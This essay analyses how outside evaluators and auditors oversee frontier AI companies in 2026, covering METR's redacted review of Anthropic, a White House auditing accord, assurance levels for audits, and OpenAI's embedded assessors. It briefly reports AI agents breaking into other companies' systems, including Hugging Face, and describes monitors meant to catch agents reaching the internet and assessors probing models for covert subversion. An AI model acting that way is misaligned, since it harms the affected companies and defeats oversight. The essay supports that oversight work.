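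Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed a veto. The terms changed quickly. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an agreement that let Anthropic edit the summary.

| Published in 2026 | What METR mainly used | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
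|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 working days of testing | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final wording |
| 20 October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| 5 November, automated research | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

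Anthropic cut a great deal from METR's autumn review, when it could only redact, but nothing when it had the power to block the whole review. This is probably because METR had seen far more in the autumn, including more that Anthropic wanted to keep private. Better access therefore gives the reviewer more information but may not let the public check more of the review.

METR had one important protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right in the opening paragraph of the assessment. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

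Anthropic redacted evidence for some of the most important findings. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That finding would worry a government more than the factor of two, but Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

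There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR did not take Anthropic's money, and did not need to, because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw what they wanted to see. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid a fight over redactions, even if this never affects its conclusions.

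### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster.

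This is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found ways to double its rate of progress, publishing them could speed up companies with weaker safeguards. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. One case suggests that the company had been more secretive than it needed to be. Anthropic had said privately that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR's review published this remark in November, though its terms would have let Anthropic redact it as non-public information. If the remark was harmless to publish in November, it was probably harmless in August too, because a rival would learn very little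 about how to train a model from knowing that Anthropic was unsure about a number.

The redacted training data may well be different. Anthropic could help readers judge by separating redacted material that would reveal a method from material that would reveal only a result, and by setting a date to reconsider the redactions that hide only results.

### Parliament asks for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent a letter to Anthropic's British office on 27 November. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he asked for the complete assessment by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction.

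Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote for the company that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. She also wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

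Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

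Byrne's distinction is sound, and Anthropic's first reply did not address it. Rivals gain nothing from a document that stays confidential. But a parliamentary committee is not ideal for handling technical secrets, because its members are politicians with little experience of protecting them. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models before release. Its staff could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, without repeating any of it.

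The committee can formally call for documents, but it has little practical power over a company headquartered in California. Congress has much more power. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

### What changed after the reviews

METR's work in the spring led it to expect corrections to Anthropic's public reports. Outside readers catch mistakes like a miscounted survey answer, and companies can easily fix them. The effect of the November review is harder to find.

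Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research in 2026, and the August report has a section on the change. But the new version took effect in July, before METR's long study began. METR had complained in May that Anthropic was overlooking acceleration short of full automation, which a doubling of the pace would show. The complaint may have contributed to the revision, though the only evidence for this is that it came first.

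Anthropic also changed its public position on the facts, from "not yet" in August to "may imminently meet" and then to broad agreement with METR. Neither the filing Cotra quotes nor White's letter says the company has crossed the threshold. METR has no power to declare the threshold crossed, so the decision remains with Anthropic, which would have to act on it.

Any new safeguard is also difficult to attribute to the review. White's letter mentions voluntary steps that Anthropic has begun taking, but links them to five principles for AI safety legislation that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out in an essay that week. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written question from a Conservative MP with a Foreign Office minister's reply, refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. Neither the question nor the reply connects the pause with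 METR.

Other revisions came from inside the company. In August Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological requests had a gap for eleven months, and it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Staff can notice a faulty classifier long before outside reviewers do, but they are less well placed to judge whether their employer has reached a threshold that might oblige it to delay a product. METR's review contributed most to that judgment.

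METR published its review late, however, 113 days after the date of the models it was judging. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic had by then made as much progress as would previously have taken more than seven months, and its staff were probably using better models. A reviewer with continuous access could give a provisional answer within days, before the company publishes its own. Anthropic could also promise that if such a reviewer finds it plausible that a model has crossed an early warning threshold, the company will treat the model as having crossed it until Anthropic can publish evidence otherwise.

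## The White House accord and plans for outside auditors

METR could study Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising President Trump that each would bring in outside auditors. That day, Trump also told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign the accord.

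### What the six companies promised

The accord came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways.
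2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Three of these layers are meant to check the controls in the first, which the company designs itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as judging whether AI systems work as their designers intended. If a company expects a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to reach the internet, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended. The reported terms leave the company to decide whether catching half makes the risk tolerable.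 They also don't define "independent", require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, or penalize a company that ignores them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws, so both descriptions could prove right.

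There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary accord. It needed no vote in Congress, and it covers training, the stage at which several of the summer's break-ins might have been prevented. It also commits Meta and xAI, which have been less open to outside scrutiny than Anthropic, to the same four layers. A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force once a company talks about it in public. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face action from the state's attorney general.

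### An auditor by New Year, standards a month later

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is weaker, since the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

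The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. One of its vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who in March called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

The order of the dates is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit. That could be useful if the auditor can comment on the standards while the company is still writing them. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. If a company hires an auditor on 31 December and convenes its board committee on 31 January, the auditor will have had only one month, and the committee may have little to read except the company's own account.

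### Four levels of assurance

The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January, eight months before the accord, proposes that private auditors with deep and secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with outside standards. Each audit would state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), on a scale that tells readers how far to rely on it.

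| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Obvious gaps and dangers that standard tests reveal | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the workings of key systems; safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
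| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; the right to examine any decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, short-notice visits by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says it has not secretly trained a model without safeguards. At AAL-1 the auditor takes its word. At AAL-2 the auditor sees records of how the company divided its computing power but assumes nobody has faked them, so the auditor could miss a hidden run. At AAL-3 the auditor watches all major training runs and tracks the computing power, so a large secret run would probably show up as computing power unaccounted for. At AAL-4 the auditor also checks the chips, in case the company has tampered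 with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues think a check this strict might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and want it as a minimum for all frontier AI. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach AAL-2. Nobody can yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4. They think heavy investment might make AAL-3 feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but are very unsure of the dates and costs.

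The scale applies to companies as well as to models, because an accurate audit of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. A developer may have a well-behaved public chatbot and a riskier research model that outsiders never see. OpenAI's models had not been released when they broke into Hugging Face, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT that month would have missed the danger. An audit can also go out of date when the developer connects a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

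Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment and would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But the proposal would also impose restrictions on these organizations, and the paper's argument for deeper access doesn't depend on who makes it.

### The first named assessors

OpenAI has gone furthest in naming its outside auditors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its work from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI presents this as meeting its commitments under the accord, and he finds that claim plausible.

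Apollo looks for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers, and examines whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce reviews the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

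The accord doesn't specify how long an audit must last or how deep the auditor's access must go, so its audits can't be placed on the scale of assurance levels. A company could hire an auditor for two weeks, show it a few documents and still keep its promise. The OpenAI pilots have published terms, so some of them can be placed roughly.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on site at OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. The pilot's length is typical of AAL-1, but some of the documents belong to AAL-2. Transluce writes that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

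Apollo comes closer to AAL-2. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can see training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), training data and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Even if the team began on the day of the announcement, its four months would end in mid-March, well after the date for the board committee's meeting.

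The main weakness is the assessors' limited access to employees. In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If she is right, the other two lack the interviews with key staff that Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1.

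Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a serious worry is unlikely to raise it under those conditions, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits might leave Apollo without a definite answer.

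OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A pilot is a sensible way to learn how to share secrets safely, and OpenAI volunteered to run one. But a board committee that reads the results in January should not treat them as an audit of the company, because OpenAI said these first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. The accord's controls also cover biological and chemical threats, so checking all the controls would require further audits.

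### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. OpenAI chose its four assessors and must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has also said what it wants outsiders to examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because attackers could exploit them before they are fixed. Brundage and colleagues accept that a company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but they want the auditor to choose the methods and to widen the inquiry if it finds something unexpected. METR has part of this freedom because it sets its own priorities within the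 training run that OpenAI selected.

On payment, Brundage and colleagues start from the rule that a fee must not depend on the result, which Illinois has written into its audit law. They consider this insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They would add several rules:

- The lead auditor owns no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team discloses any they own.
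- The audit firm doesn't also sell the company advice.
- People moving between a developer and an auditor wait for a cooling-off period.
- No single client provides a large part of the firm's income.

The last rule would be hard to keep in such a small industry. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories, at equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could find other kinds of work.

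Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment, although OpenAI supplies its computing power, devices and workspace. It still depends on OpenAI, which decides whether to grant it further access and whether to invite it back. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer. But a firm that helps OpenAI's researchers debug training should not also certify the outcome, so Goodfire would be a poor choice for the accord's external auditor.

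Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors indirectly, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited. For example, the six signatories could pay into a common fund, and another body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. This would be a modest step, since New York's new office for frontier AI can already charge large developers for its costs.

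Neither the reported terms of the accord nor those Transluce published specify who may dismiss an assessor, or on what grounds. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can complain to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. The public will see less, because OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, the kind that broke into Hugging Face. The simplest protection against a quiet dismissal would be to require a company to tell its board committee and the public why it dropped an auditor, and to let the auditor reply.

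An auditor's independence will not help much without good tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI, and Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. The accord asks the board committee to make sure that problems get fixed, but it doesn't require the auditor to agree that they have been fixed before a release.

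### Who should write the standards

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, from unnamed sources, that these three signatories intend to set up a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, on their own and without government oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body modelled on self-regulation in finance.

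That last detail differs greatly from the financial model. FINRA, the private regulator for American stockbrokers, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them, but it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can reject its rules. Without such a supervisor, three competitors could set a standard that all three already meet, or one that suits them and burdens a smaller rival.

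Brundage and colleagues also borrow from finance. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies to inspect the auditors of listed companies. They propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could keep pace with the industry and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards.

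The companies have an argument for drafting the standard first. They know which tests are obsolete, a private body could issue a standard within weeks, and a good industry draft would save a later regulator a lot of work. The objection is to letting the companies also decide who is qualified to audit them and whether an audit was good enough. The new body could answer most of this objection by publishing its drafts, including people from outside the industry and agreeing in advance to give a public authority final approval.

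### Who has to prove that a model is dangerous

The accord doesn't let the government stop a release, so Congress would have to grant that power. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, so the draft lacks the accreditation that Brundage and colleagues want.

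The burden and standard of proof can decide a case by themselves. Suppose the best evidence puts the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe at 10%. The model stays on sale if the government has to show that this is more likely than not, but comes off the market if the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%. The two rules give opposite results for any estimate between 1% and 50%, and most good-faith estimates about a new frontier model would probably fall in that range or be too vague to place.

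The word "imminent" makes the standard even harder to meet. A model might teach someone to make a weapon that takes two years to build. The danger would be real on the day of release, but a judge could reasonably hold that it was not imminent. By the time it was, people might have copied the model or finished learning from it.

Supporters of a court test can point to the June order that led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5. The company said it had received no detailed written support for the order. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have had to present their evidence to a judge first. This requirement would protect against a mistaken or political order, and Anthropic has had more reason than most to want it, having also fought the Pentagon's designation.

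Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. Their concern about proof is understandable because the developer holds most of the evidence. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, and a government lawyer without such access would have little evidence to show a court. The European Union divides the burden differently. The developer of a model above the compute threshold may sell it, but must assess and reduce its systemic risks unless the developer can show that it poses none. The Commission has to act if it wants to take a model off the market.

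Congress has passed none of these proposals. Anthropic's proposal was still a draft in October, and the company had conceded that a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Jay Obernolte's narrower bill, which would give the federal testing centre a basis in law, passed a House committee in June and still needs votes in both chambers. The bill concerns the centre's status and funding, so it would not settle who has to prove what about safety.

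Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses an auditor access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it could not see, as financial auditors may. Congress could make a court test fairer by telling judges to do the same. The government would normally have to prove that a model was dangerous, but a developer that had kept its auditor away from that model would have to prove it was safe. Companies would then have a reason to give their auditors more access than the accord requires.
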